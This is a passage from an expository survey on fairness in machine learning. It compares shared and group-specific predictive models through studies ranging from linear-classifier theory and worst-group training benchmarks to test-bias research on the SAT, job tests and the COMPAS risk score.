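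Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, analyzed this effect in linear classifiers with many features. In their model, each group is a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own true dividing line. They calculated a single classifier's accuracy for each group using a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but the results matched their simulations.

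When the small group supplied a tenth of the cases and the two lines were similar enough, the small group did better with the shared classifier than with one trained on its own cases. With a moderate amount of data, the large group did better with the shared classifier too. With very little data, the shared classifier fitted chance patterns, which reduced the small group's accuracy most. With a lot of data, the large group no longer benefited from sharing, because its own cases were enough.

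Even when the true lines are identical, the shared classifier's accuracy for one group can be less than 80% of its accuracy for the other. This happens when one group has mostly positive outcomes, the other has mostly negative ones, and one group is much larger. A likely reason is that, with few cases per feature, the classifier tends to predict the most common outcome in the training data, which is the larger group's usual outcome. The gap is wider when data are scarce, and in this example it disappears when both groups have the same number of cases.

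Even when each group supplies half the cases, the classifier can be less accurate for the group whose cloud is more spread out. A tightly clustered group can be a tenth of the data and still get the higher accuracy.

When a shared formula predicts a number, unequal sample sizes need not cause a gap in accuracy between the groups. If the features vary in the same way in both groups and the designer knows how they vary, the result of Fallah and colleagues implies that having only a sample adds the same expected error for both groups, whatever their sample sizes.

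Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also propose a compromise between pooling and separating. They train a classifier for each group at the same time and add a penalty to the training objective:

(γ/2) × (squared distance between the two sets of weights).

With γ = 0, the classifiers are separate. As γ grows, their weights converge, but each group keeps its own cutoff. The best γ is zero when the groups' lines are unrelated and very large when they are identical. The developer can choose it by testing different values on cases held back from training. In their calculations, the method made both groups' accuracy higher and the gap between them smaller than reweighting the cases did. The method requires the developer to use group membership.

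### When sharing changes the gap

Pooling can also shrink a gap caused by unreliable records. Suppose two groups have the same true weight and 100 cases each, but the random variation in the records has a variance of 1 in one group and 4 in the other. With separate rules, errors in the estimated weight add 0.01 to the squared error in the first group and 0.04 in the second. A pooled rule that averages the two estimates adds 0.0125 in both, which removes this gap but slightly raises the error for the group with better records.

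Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They also find the same effect in a neural network trained on coloured digits. These figures measure how far predictions are from the true pattern. If the outcomes themselves, and not just the records, are less predictable in one group, predictions for that group will be less accurate even when they match the true pattern.

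Sharing one model can also widen the gap between groups. Subramonian and colleagues compare the gap under one shared model with the gap under separate models, and find that which is wider depends on the size of the model. In one set of calculations, with equally large groups whose true weights partly differed, the shared model generally had the wider gap when it had more parameters than training cases, and the narrower gap when it had fewer. A strong penalty on large weights made the two gaps about equal.

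They also found that the minority's error can stay higher however large the model becomes, even though the true weights are the same in both groups. This happens when some features vary in the minority but are always zero in the majority. For example, a lender's form might have entries about credit history abroad that most applicants leave blank. The majority's cases then contain no information about the weights on those entries, so the model has to learn them from the minority's cases alone. The gap is larger when more of the features are of this kind.

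## Experiments comparing one rule with separate rules

Experiments give some idea of how often real records come close to the bad cases in the proofs. Researchers train one shared rule and a separate rule for each group on the same data, then compare their errors on cases held back from training.

### Data sets with stand-in groups

In 2018, Dwork and colleagues ran one of the earlier comparisons, using data sets from OpenML, a public collection. They gathered 47 and analysed 45, after dropping a few that a linear formula could predict almost perfectly. They had no data on characteristics such as race, so they split each data set into groups by an arbitrary yes-or-no feature, the first with at least 100 cases in each group. In two of the 47 data sets this feature is labelled sex, and in others it is the airline, the speaker, or the row of the white king on a chessboard.

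Dwork and colleagues compared a linear formula that left out group membership, one that included it as a column, and a separate formula for each group. Each task was to predict a number between 0 and 1 from at most 20 features, using the formula with the smallest squared error. The score was the average of the two groups' errors, so a group of 100 counted as much as a group of 10,000.

The single formula with a column for group was clearly more accurate on a number of data sets than separate formulas that each learned only from their own group. The likely reason is sample size. A formula with 20 features has 21 numbers to estimate. If a group has only 80 cases to learn from, the estimation errors add at least a quarter to the squared error that chance variation causes. With 8,000 cases, they add about 0.3%. A column for group adds only one number to estimate, using data from everyone.

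### Borrowing cases from the other group

Dwork and colleagues' remedy was to let each group's formula learn from the other group's cases too, but at a reduced weight. For each group, the software minimises

(errors in the group) + θ × (errors in the other group),

where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the rules are separate. At θ = 1 every case counts equally, whichever group it comes from. With θ = 1/16, 900 borrowed cases count as about 56. The software tries 0 and the powers of two from 1/1024 to 1, and keeps the value with the lowest error on held-back cases. Each group gets its own θ.

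The earlier example of a lender with 100 cases from one group and 900 from another shows why this helps. The lender estimates one weight, and the table gives the error that estimation adds for the small group, in thousandths:

| Difference between true weights | Separate | Pooled | Borrowing at the best θ | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.31 |
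| 0.2 | 10 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 0.03 |

Borrowing at the best θ is never worse than pooling or separating. In practice the gain is a little smaller, because the lender doesn't know the true difference and has to choose θ from held-out cases.

Dwork and colleagues also worked out when a group has enough cases to do without the other group's data. Suppose the margin by which one rule beats another differs by at most Δ between the two groups. A group should then stop using the other's data once it has (2/Δ²) × log(2 × number of candidate rules / δ) cases of its own, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate rules, a δ of 5% and a Δ of 10 points, that is about 2,100 cases. If Δ is 5 points, it is about 8,500. The more alike the groups are, the more cases a group needs before it should stop using the other's data.

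With borrowing, separate rules beat the group-blind formula on many of the data sets and did worse on far fewer. Dwork and colleagues conclude only that separate rules can reduce error on some data sets for some features. The experiments support little more than that, because the groups include ones defined by airlines and chess pieces.

### When both groups have plenty of data

Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with 40 OpenML data sets, choosing the stand-in group in the same way. Every group had at least 8,000 cases, so small samples were much less of a problem. They compared separate rules with the group-blind rule that does best for the worse-served group, first using logistic regression and then decision trees with up to seven successive splits.

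They plotted each data set by how often the groups' best rules disagree and how far apart the groups' feature distributions are, the two quantities in their bounds. Separate rules helped little where the best rules mostly agreed. Only two data sets combined strong disagreement with similar feature distributions, the case in which the bounds imply a benefit, and separate rules helped a lot in both. One of the two was a data set in which Dwork and colleagues had used the airline as the group.

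In the remaining data sets, the groups differed in both respects. Separate rules brought a noticeable benefit in all of these data sets with logistic regression, but only a small benefit in some of them with decision trees. This fits Wang and colleagues' conjecture that separate rules matter less when the shared rule is more flexible.

Two clear cases out of 40 suggest that a strong conflict between groups is uncommon when the groups are arbitrary. The experiment can't show how common such conflicts are between groups defined by race or sex, because people who differ in race or sex may also differ in schooling, work and medical care, all of which can change what a feature predicts.

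### Women in suits

Dwork and colleagues also ran one small test with men and women. They collected 506 photographs of people in suits (462 men and 44 women) and 1,295 of people not in suits. A neural network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier used those numbers to recognise suits. They trained one classifier on all the photographs and two separate classifiers, one on the men in suits and one on the women in suits. Both separate classifiers were also trained on all the photographs of people not in suits. Sharing these negative examples is another form of borrowing.

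They then listed the ten women each method ranked most likely to be wearing a suit. Eight women appeared on every list. The shared classifier's other two choices were a woman in a tuxedo and a woman in a blazer, clothes more typical of the men in the data. Adding a column for gender didn't change its list, because the column raises or lowers every woman's score by the same amount.

Both methods were 94.5% accurate, and the shared classifier found one more suit than the two separate classifiers did. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because women in suits make up 2.4% of the photographs, and a classifier could miss all 44 and still be 97.6% accurate. Dwork and colleagues call the result anecdotal because the sample was small and they made several choices by hand.

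### Income, intensive care and book reviews

In preliminary runs on data from real social groups, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier for each group, and the error rates of both groups went up. They give no figures but attribute the increase to smaller samples, since neither classifier could learn from the other group's data. They therefore used one classifier for everybody in their main experiments and looked for the causes of the remaining gaps in error between the groups.

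The first task was to predict from census records which of 32,561 adults earned more than $50,000. Chen and colleagues mainly used random forests, which average many decision trees, and logistic regression gave similar results. The error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men (95% interval 1.6 to 15.4), because about three tenths of the men earned that much, compared with only about a tenth of the women. But the classifier missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. This difference was much larger among managers and executives, where the classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the census features may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

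Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating to unlimited data still gave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

For the second task, they trained a logistic regression on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The model used the 10,000 most frequent words in notes from the first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3% of the total and white patients, the largest ethnic group, made up about 71%. Black patients had almost the same death rate as Hispanic patients but a different error rate, so base rates do not explain the gap between them.

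The widest gaps appeared within particular diseases. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other", which Chen and colleagues round to a difference of up to 20%. The 12% figure is uncertain because the data include only 832 Hispanic patients, and each test used a fifth of them, about 166 people, only some of whom had cancer. Chen and colleagues estimate that more notes of the same kind wouldn't reduce the errors for cancer patients, and recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

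The accuracy gap in the third task had a different cause and remedy. A model used the text of 13,244 book reviews to predict how many stars each reviewer gave. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error for those was 0.358, compared with 0.224 for books by men. In a further test with linear regression, Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. More data from the smaller group therefore lowered its error, which separate rules could not do.

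### Adding noise on purpose

Khani and Liang showed mathematically that equal measurement noise can affect two groups unequally if their averages or variances differ. In 2020 they tested this on three data sets by adding the same amount of random noise to every feature and measuring how the gaps between the groups changed. They compared a shared formula with one that also used group membership as a feature, but did not train separate rules for each group.

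In data on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, grouped by race, more noise widened the gap in squared error. In the records of 20,798 law students, the effect of noise depended on whether students were grouped by race or by sex. When they were grouped by race, average final grades were 0.87 standard deviations apart, and 86% of the students were white. As noise increased, the shared formula became less accurate for the minority than for white students. When the formula included a column for group, the gap in squared error did not grow. When students were grouped by sex, average grades were almost identical, and noise did not affect any gap. In a third data set, of 649 secondary school students, average grades differed moderately by sex. As noise increased, the formula increasingly overestimated the grades of one sex and underestimated those of the other, but the gap in squared error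 did not widen.

The result for men and women at law school was thus the same as it would be for two identical groups, as the theory predicts. However, the added noise was artificial, and Khani and Liang note that their proof assumes the patterns are linear and the same in both groups, which may not be true of real data.

### Separate models in recent medical studies

More recent experiments also disagree about separate models. Those in medical imaging use neural networks, which are more flexible than a linear classifier, but the choice between one model for everyone and one for each group is the same. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) compares a model for classifying skin lesions, trained on a balanced mix of skin tones, with a separate model for each of three skin tone groups. Over 20 runs, the separate models were better for all three groups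 at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones, and the gaps between groups shrank on every measure. Balancing the data was not enough to match these results, perhaps because a lesion looks so different on dark and light skin that examples from one are a poor guide to the other.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, studied patients who had undergone different tests. A group here is everyone with the same set of tests. A single ordinary model can use only the tests that all groups share, while a separate model can use everything recorded for its own group. Konti and colleagues also designed a hybrid, in which each group has its own first stage and all groups share the final one. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group:

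| Data | One model, shared tests | One model, trained for the worst group | Separate models | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, 17,005 adults | 65.0% | 66.5% | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| Four heart hospitals, 920 patients | 64.4% | 65.9% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Breast imaging, 128,680 exams | not possible | not possible | 41.4% | 62.2% |

Separate models did worst in the survey, where the shared tests already provided most of the information. They did well in the hospitals, probably partly because they could use tests that the single model had to ignore. In breast imaging, the task was to choose among four categories of breast density. No test was common to all groups, so a single model could not be trained on shared tests. Group sizes ranged from 65 to 73,040 exams, and some groups had too few to train a good separate model.

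Sex or race may also be the wrong way to divide people. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that learns from the data which classifier to use for which people. On five real data sets, its classifiers performed better than separate classifiers for groups based on a sensitive attribute.

### Training for the worst group

Many researchers now keep one model and change what training aims for. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. The software first gives every group equal weight. After each round, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(γ × loss), where the loss measures the model's current training error on that group and γ is a chosen step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and γ is 1, their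 new weights are 27% and 73%. The group with the highest loss gains weight until the model improves for it or another group has the highest loss. The aim is the minimax rule, with the loss in place of the error rate.

The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. A second test, CelebA, asks whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs show blond men. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* brings together results for both, mostly from earlier papers:

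| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Just train twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Neural classification tree | 88.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% |

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case. Just train twice doesn't use group labels in training. It trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a new one that gives extra weight to the cases the first got wrong, most of which tend to come from the small groups. Deep feature reweighting keeps an ordinary network's features and retrains only the last layer, which is a linear classifier, on a dataset with equal numbers of cases from each group.

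The neural classification tree, the paper's own method, comes closest to using separate rules. After a first round of training, it sends the photographs that the model got right to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, each with its own classifier. For a new photograph, the branch with the highest score determines the prediction. The method receives no group labels, yet the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men.

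### When the average pays

Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 27 percentage points on Waterbirds and 49 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 4.6 and 2.9 points. A small drop in the average can affect more people than a large gain for a small group. If the CelebA test photographs have the same mix as the training set, 85 in every 10,000 show blond men. Group DRO then classifies at least 42 more of them correctly, but makes about 330 more mistakes about everyone else. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the mistakes affect people, and mistakes about hair colour matter little.

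The loss of accuracy is small when the features that work for everyone are nearly sufficient. A bird's shape and plumage identify it almost as well as its background does, so deep feature reweighting lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.6 points. In the example of the website that judges accounts by name and age, age alone was a much weaker guide, and the minimax rule lowered the majority's accuracy by 14.6 points.

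Sometimes the worst group gains almost nothing. The same paper includes photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, and measures the chance that a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. On images without patches, this chance was 0.922 with ordinary training and 0.923 with Group DRO. Over all images, it fell from 0.957 with ordinary training to 0.933 with Group DRO.

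Extra weight also can't help a group that is missing from the data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Group DRO reached 82.2% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds when the training set included birds on the wrong background. Without any such birds, its worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6%, and its average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 65.3%. Every bird in the training photographs then had a matching background, so the model couldn't learn from the data to ignore the background.

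Even with all the groups present, 82.2% is well below the 90.7% in the table for the same method and benchmark. Results vary more in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which retrains only the linear last layer on Waterbirds and CelebA. Under ordinary training, the worst group's accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the settings, and methods designed to help that group averaged between 63% and 95%. These figures differ greatly from published ones, partly because the features came from a deliberately simple training setup. So a difference of a few points between two methods in different papers means little.

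Konti and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a group can have the highest loss simply because its outcomes are hard to predict. The lender with only payment records can't get below 13% errors in group A or 25% in group B. If a rule makes 20% errors in A and 25% in B, training for the worst group keeps adding weight to B, which can't improve, and gives too little weight to A, which can. Konti and colleagues instead compare each group's loss with the lowest loss it could reach. They estimate this by training models on that group alone and testing them on held-back patients. The estimate can be poor for small groups. For one hospital with 123 patients, the allowance for uncertainty lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made it almost uninformative. On the health survey, ordinary Group DRO with the shared tests still had a lower worst-group loss than their method.

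### How far benchmark groups resemble social groups

A group in these benchmarks is usually a combination of the correct label and another attribute. *SAGE* (2026), a method for generating extra training images, uses the standard definition of worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy over all such combinations. The 40.3% for CelebA is therefore the share of blond men whom the classifier recognises as blond (men's true positive rate), not its accuracy for all men.

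*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which tests linear classifiers on image features, lists 66,874 men who aren't blond in the CelebA training set, where blond men are 2% of the men. A classifier that missed 59.7% of the blond men and made no other mistakes about men would be 98.8% accurate for men. Comparing men with women by overall accuracy would therefore miss a serious problem that comparing true positive rates would reveal.

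Some groups contain very few cases. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses a version with only 13 such photographs in the validation set, on which researchers compare settings. Classifying one more of those 13 correctly raises the group's measured accuracy by almost 8 points.

The attributes are often not social. In Waterbirds the attribute is scenery, and in the lesion images it is a coloured patch. CelebA involves men and women, but the outcome is hair colour. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or acceptable. Its attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a religion. This matters to people whose comments a website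 might wrongly remove, but a comment that mentions a religion may not come from one of its members.

Benchmarks also tend to be easier for a shared rule than lending or medicine. In Waterbirds, the background of a photograph doesn't change which type of bird it shows, so a rule that ignores this misleading cue could be right about every group. An SAT score is real evidence about both tutored and untutored applicants, but it means something different for each, and a bank that ignored it would lose information about everyone. High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shows that training can stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. It doesn't show that one rule can correctly use an informative feature that means different things for two groups.

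## Shared formulas in use: admission tests, court risk scores and kidney function

In the 1960s, American psychologists began checking whether a shared formula, a line fitted to everybody's test scores, worked equally well for Black and white applicants. Employers and colleges relied heavily on test scores, and after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 an unfair selection test was a legal problem as well as a moral one. Researchers have since made similar checks on formulas that courts and hospitals use.

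### Cleary's rule

The usual formula predicts a number, such as a student's average grade in the first year of college, from a test score:

predicted grade = a + b × score.

Software chooses a and b to minimise the squared error over all students together, so every group shares the same line. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if its predictions for that group are consistently too high or consistently too low. Suppose the line predicts an average grade of 2.8 for a group whose members go on to average 2.6. The test is biased in their favour, because a college that relies on it will expect more of them than they achieve. If they average 3.0, the test is biased against them.

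Under Cleary's definition, a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. If one group scores lower and then gets lower grades by the amount the line predicts, the test is unbiased. A formula can also be unbiased and still be much less accurate for one group, because the definition allows individual errors of any size as long as they cancel out. For example, a formula that is half a grade point too high for half of a group and half a grade point too low for the rest is unbiased for that group, even if its predictions for another group are nearly perfect.

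Cleary used the SAT to predict the grades of Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. At two colleges in the East, the regression lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, in the Southwest, they did, and a single line fitted to both groups was slightly biased in favour of Black students, predicting higher grades than they earned.

The same research included a sharper difference that Cleary's rule does not measure. A correlation shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. *Ethnic Group Membership as a Moderator of Job Performance* (O'Leary, Farr and Bartlett, 1970) notes, in a review of earlier work, that in one comparison scores on the mathematics part of the SAT had a weak correlation with white students' grades (0.25) and almost none with non-white students' grades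 (0.01).

Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 integrated institutions. At many of them, no single formula fitted both groups. When Temp applied a formula suited to the white students to the Black students, it generally predicted grades at least as high as those they earned. The results varied too much for a conclusion about all 13, and Temp urged admissions officers to study their own students routinely.

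### Tests for jobs

O'Leary and colleagues looked for similar differences at work. They asked more than 30 organisations for test scores and performance records, and about a fifth supplied data. Some of the others had too few minority employees in any one job, and many were reluctant because the subject was controversial. The researchers ended up with seven studies, which covered toll collectors, prison officers, clerks, keypunch operators and other workers, as well as a group of federal prisoners.

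Each study paired every test with every measure of performance, which gave 765 pairs in all. O'Leary and colleagues counted a test as working for a group if its correlation with performance was statistically significant:

| The test worked for | Pairs |
|---|---|
| White people only | 237 |
| Black or Latin American people only | 52 |
| Both groups | 136 |
| Neither group | 340 |

Much of the seemingly strong evidence in the first row that tests work better for white employees comes from sample size. The keypunch operators included 103 white people and 28 Black people. A correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant with 103 people, and about 0.37 with 28. A test with a correlation of 0.3 in both groups would therefore appear to work only for the white operators.

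O'Leary and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required the two groups' correlations to differ significantly from each other. Under this standard, the most common pattern, in which a test worked for only one group and the groups did not differ in average scores or performance, fell from 163 pairs to 15. They still gave more weight to the first count because they found it hard to justify using a test on people for whom nobody had shown that it worked. That is a reasonable view about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that the two groups needed different lines.

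### A reversed pattern among toll collectors

An earlier study reported by O'Leary and colleagues, Lopez (1966), came close to the mirror-image case. It compared toll collectors' scores on a clerical aptitude test with how accurately they handled tolls. The correlation was 0.19 for white collectors and −0.23 for non-white ones, both statistically significant. The groups had similar average scores, so a line fitted to everybody would have been almost flat. To make the best use of the test, an employer would have had to hire white applicants with high scores and non-white applicants with low ones.

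Scores and accuracy were correlated in opposite directions in the two groups, but both correlations were weak. Suppose scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, and the employer predicts that everyone with an above-average score will be more accurate than average. With Lopez's correlations, this shared rule would be right about 56% of the time for white collectors and 43% for non-white collectors. Reversing the rule for non-white collectors would make it right about 57% of the time for them. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the test was of little use for either group under either rule. Lopez had also increased the size of the correlations to allow for the narrow range of scores among people who already had the job, and O'Leary and colleagues did not know whether the unadjusted figures were significant.

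In their own data, O'Leary and colleagues found significant correlations in opposite directions in 4 of the 765 pairs. Chance would have produced about one such pair if none of the tests had predicted anything. Four is not much more than that, particularly since the same employees appear in many of the pairs.

*Ethnic Group Membership as a Moderator in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Farr, O'Leary and colleagues, 1971), a follow-up study, examined another 400 pairs and found no reversed patterns. Its participants included taxi drivers, students, Marines and sewing machine operators. Less traditional measures, including driving simulators, questionnaires about people's backgrounds and tests meant to depend less on culture, were no fairer or more accurate, although the researchers had hoped they would be fairer. In one of the studies, participants did short learning tasks before taking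 a course. The slopes of the two racial groups' lines never differed significantly, but the intercepts did in about half of the comparisons. Two parallel lines fit that pattern, so shared weights with a separate cutoff for each group would be enough.

### Who rated the employees

In 717 of the 765 pairs, the measure of performance was a supervisor's rating, and O'Leary and colleagues could not estimate how biased the ratings were. They counted 97 pairs in which the common line would have disadvantaged minority applicants, because white people scored higher on the test but did not perform better. In another 122 pairs, the common line would have disadvantaged white applicants, because white people had better measured performance without scoring higher on the test. All 122 used ratings, so bias in the ratings could affect which group the common line appears to disadvantage.

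If supervisors rated Black employees lower than their work deserved, a test that treated both groups alike would seem to favour Black applicants. A biased test could also pass Cleary's check if the ratings shared the same bias. Farr and colleagues warn against calling a test fair simply because it correctly predicts that one group will do worse. The studies included only people who had been in their jobs for at least three months, so their results don't directly cover applicants whom the employers had turned away.

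### College grades by race and sex

Newer studies of college grades have far more people. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, used the records of 223,858 students at 171 four-year colleges. The College Board, which owns the SAT, published the study. They predicted first-year grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, from SAT scores, from high school grades and from both together. The table gives the average error of the shared formula for each group:

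| Group | Students | SAT only | School grades only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 126,778 | 0.12 too low | 0.06 too low | 0.09 too low |
| Men | 97,080 | 0.16 too high | 0.08 too high | 0.11 too high |
| Black | 16,004 | 0.13 too high | 0.18 too high | 0.10 too high |
| Hispanic | 47,175 | 0.04 too high | 0.10 too high | 0.05 too high |
| White | 122,750 | 0.04 too low | 0.05 too low | 0.03 too low |
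| Asian | 25,209 | 0.02 too low | 0.08 too low | 0.03 too low |

By Cleary's rule, the SAT is biased against women and in favour of men. The average errors for women and men differ by 0.28, compared with 0.17 for Black and white students. If a college used the SAT and high school grades to admit everyone with a predicted grade of at least 3.0, women at the cutoff would average about 3.1 and men about 2.9. Dropping the SAT would help women but increase the error for Black students, because high school grades overpredict their results by more than the SAT does.

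Marini and colleagues consider these errors minor. With both measures, the average error was below a fifth of a standard deviation for every group except Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, a group of only 319 students. Predictions for individual students are much less accurate, typically off by more than half a grade point.

When a separate formula using both measures was fitted to each group, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.62 for white students and 0.52 for Black students. The formulas therefore explained about 38% of the variation in white students' grades and 27% of the variation in Black students' grades. Using separate formulas would leave most of this difference in place, because even the best linear formula for Black students predicts their grades less closely.

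At highly selective colleges, the lines relating SAT scores to college grades are almost parallel for different racial groups. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied 14,620 students at several colleges from a group of twelve that includes the Ivy League, Stanford and MIT. They compared underrepresented minority students, such as Black and Hispanic students, with everyone else, adjusting for high school grades, family income and other characteristics. Each extra 100 SAT points was associated with a GPA 0.104 points higher for the minority students and 0.108 points higher for the others. But at the same SAT score, the minority students' GPAs were 0.11 points lower, so a minority student who scored 1,500 did about as well as another student who scored 1,400.

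Friedman and colleagues conclude that the test has no calibration bias, meaning that it does not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds. Cleary's definition of bias includes errors in either direction, so a difference worth 100 SAT points would be a bias in the minority students' favour. The slope also differed for students whose parents had not been to college. An extra 100 points went with 0.079 more grade points for them and 0.112 more for other students, so a shared formula gives their scores too much weight, though it correctly predicts higher grades from higher scores.

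All of these students had been admitted, which makes the results harder to interpret. A student who got into a selective college with a low score probably had other strengths, which may also have raised their grades. Friedman and colleagues point out that this does not affect their comparison as long as it works the same way in every group.

An average over many colleges can also hide differences between them. Herman Aguinis and colleagues reanalysed data on 475,000 students at 176 colleges, as Higher Ed Dive reported. Predictions from the SAT mathematics section differed by sex at 16% of the colleges and between Latino and white students at 19%. The usual statistical test would find significant differences at about 5% of colleges by chance alone, so some of these are probably real, but most colleges showed none.

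### How much an unreliable test explains

In the earlier example of a college that sees only a test score, luck on the day made the shared line predict too high for the lower-scoring group and too low for the higher-scoring one. A rough calculation shows how much of the real errors luck could explain. If two students from different groups have the same score, their expected knowledge differs by

(share of the variation within groups that is luck) × (difference between the groups' average scores).

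In the data of Marini and colleagues, white students averaged 1,206 on the SAT and Black students 1,076, a difference of 130 points. Suppose luck causes a tenth of the variation in scores within each group. A Black student and a white student with the same score then differ by 13 points in expected knowledge. If 100 points of knowledge correspond to 0.2 grade points, the expected difference in grades is about 0.03 points, compared with the 0.17 observed. Luck would therefore produce a difference in the observed direction, but it explains only a small part of it.

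Luck can't explain the difference between men and women. Women averaged 50 points less than men, so luck would make the shared line predict too high for women and too low for men, the opposite of what happened. Something else must cause the difference, and Marini and colleagues list several possible causes from earlier research, including courses with stricter or more lenient grading and differences in students' experiences at college.

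Anything that affects grades and is missing from the formula can have the same effect as luck. In *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) tested whether high schools have this effect, using students who went from New York City's public high schools to the City University of New York. Black and Hispanic students often attend high schools whose graduates of every race get lower college grades than their scores predict. Among students from the same high school, Mbekeani and Koretz found no differential prediction by race. The apparent difference between races may therefore be partly a difference between schools.

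### Predicting who will pass

Colleges can also use such a formula to give a yes-or-no answer, which makes it a linear classifier. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, Sanchez (2025) predicted whether students would reach a C average in their first year. The study came from the company behind the ACT admission test. It covered 4,711 students at ten public institutions in one southern state and tested the classifiers on 1,413 of them. The classifiers were logistic regressions on ACT scores, high school grades, sex, family income and facts about the student's high school, with and without race.

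| Rule | All students | African American students |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with race | 82.9% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression without race | 83.2% | 69.4% |
| Boosted trees without race | 83.0% | 67.6% |

The last row shows a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. Logistic regression without race is about 85% accurate for students who are not African American, about 16 points higher than for African American students. The test data included only 173 African American students, so the 95% interval for their accuracy is wide, about 62% to 76%, but all of it is well below 85%.

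Neither adding race as a feature nor using the more flexible rule made predictions for African American students more accurate. This suggests that the features leave out too much, though Sanchez did not try fully separate rules. The base rate is another likely cause. Based on the published figures, about 83% of all the test students reached a C average, so predicting that everyone would reach it would have been right almost as often as these formulas. If a smaller share of African American students reached a C average, a rule that nearly always predicts success would be less accurate for them for that reason alone.

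### Risk scores in court

COMPAS is a commercial score that some American courts consult in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. It combines a person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire and ranks the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

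Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used the same records of 7,214 defendants to train a logistic regression on only two features, age and the number of previous convictions. They repeatedly trained it on 80% of the defendants and tested it on the rest. It was 66.8% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. The results by race were also similar:

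| | COMPAS, Black | COMPAS, white | Two features, Black | Two features, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 21.6% | 46.1% |

The accuracy gap is small for COMPAS and almost zero for the two-feature rule, but the mistakes for Black and white defendants go in opposite directions. Among people with no new charge, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. Among people who did face a new charge, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same in both groups. Among defendants with a high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants faced a new charge. This dispute led Chouldechova to show that such measures cannot all be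 equal between groups when their base rates differ.

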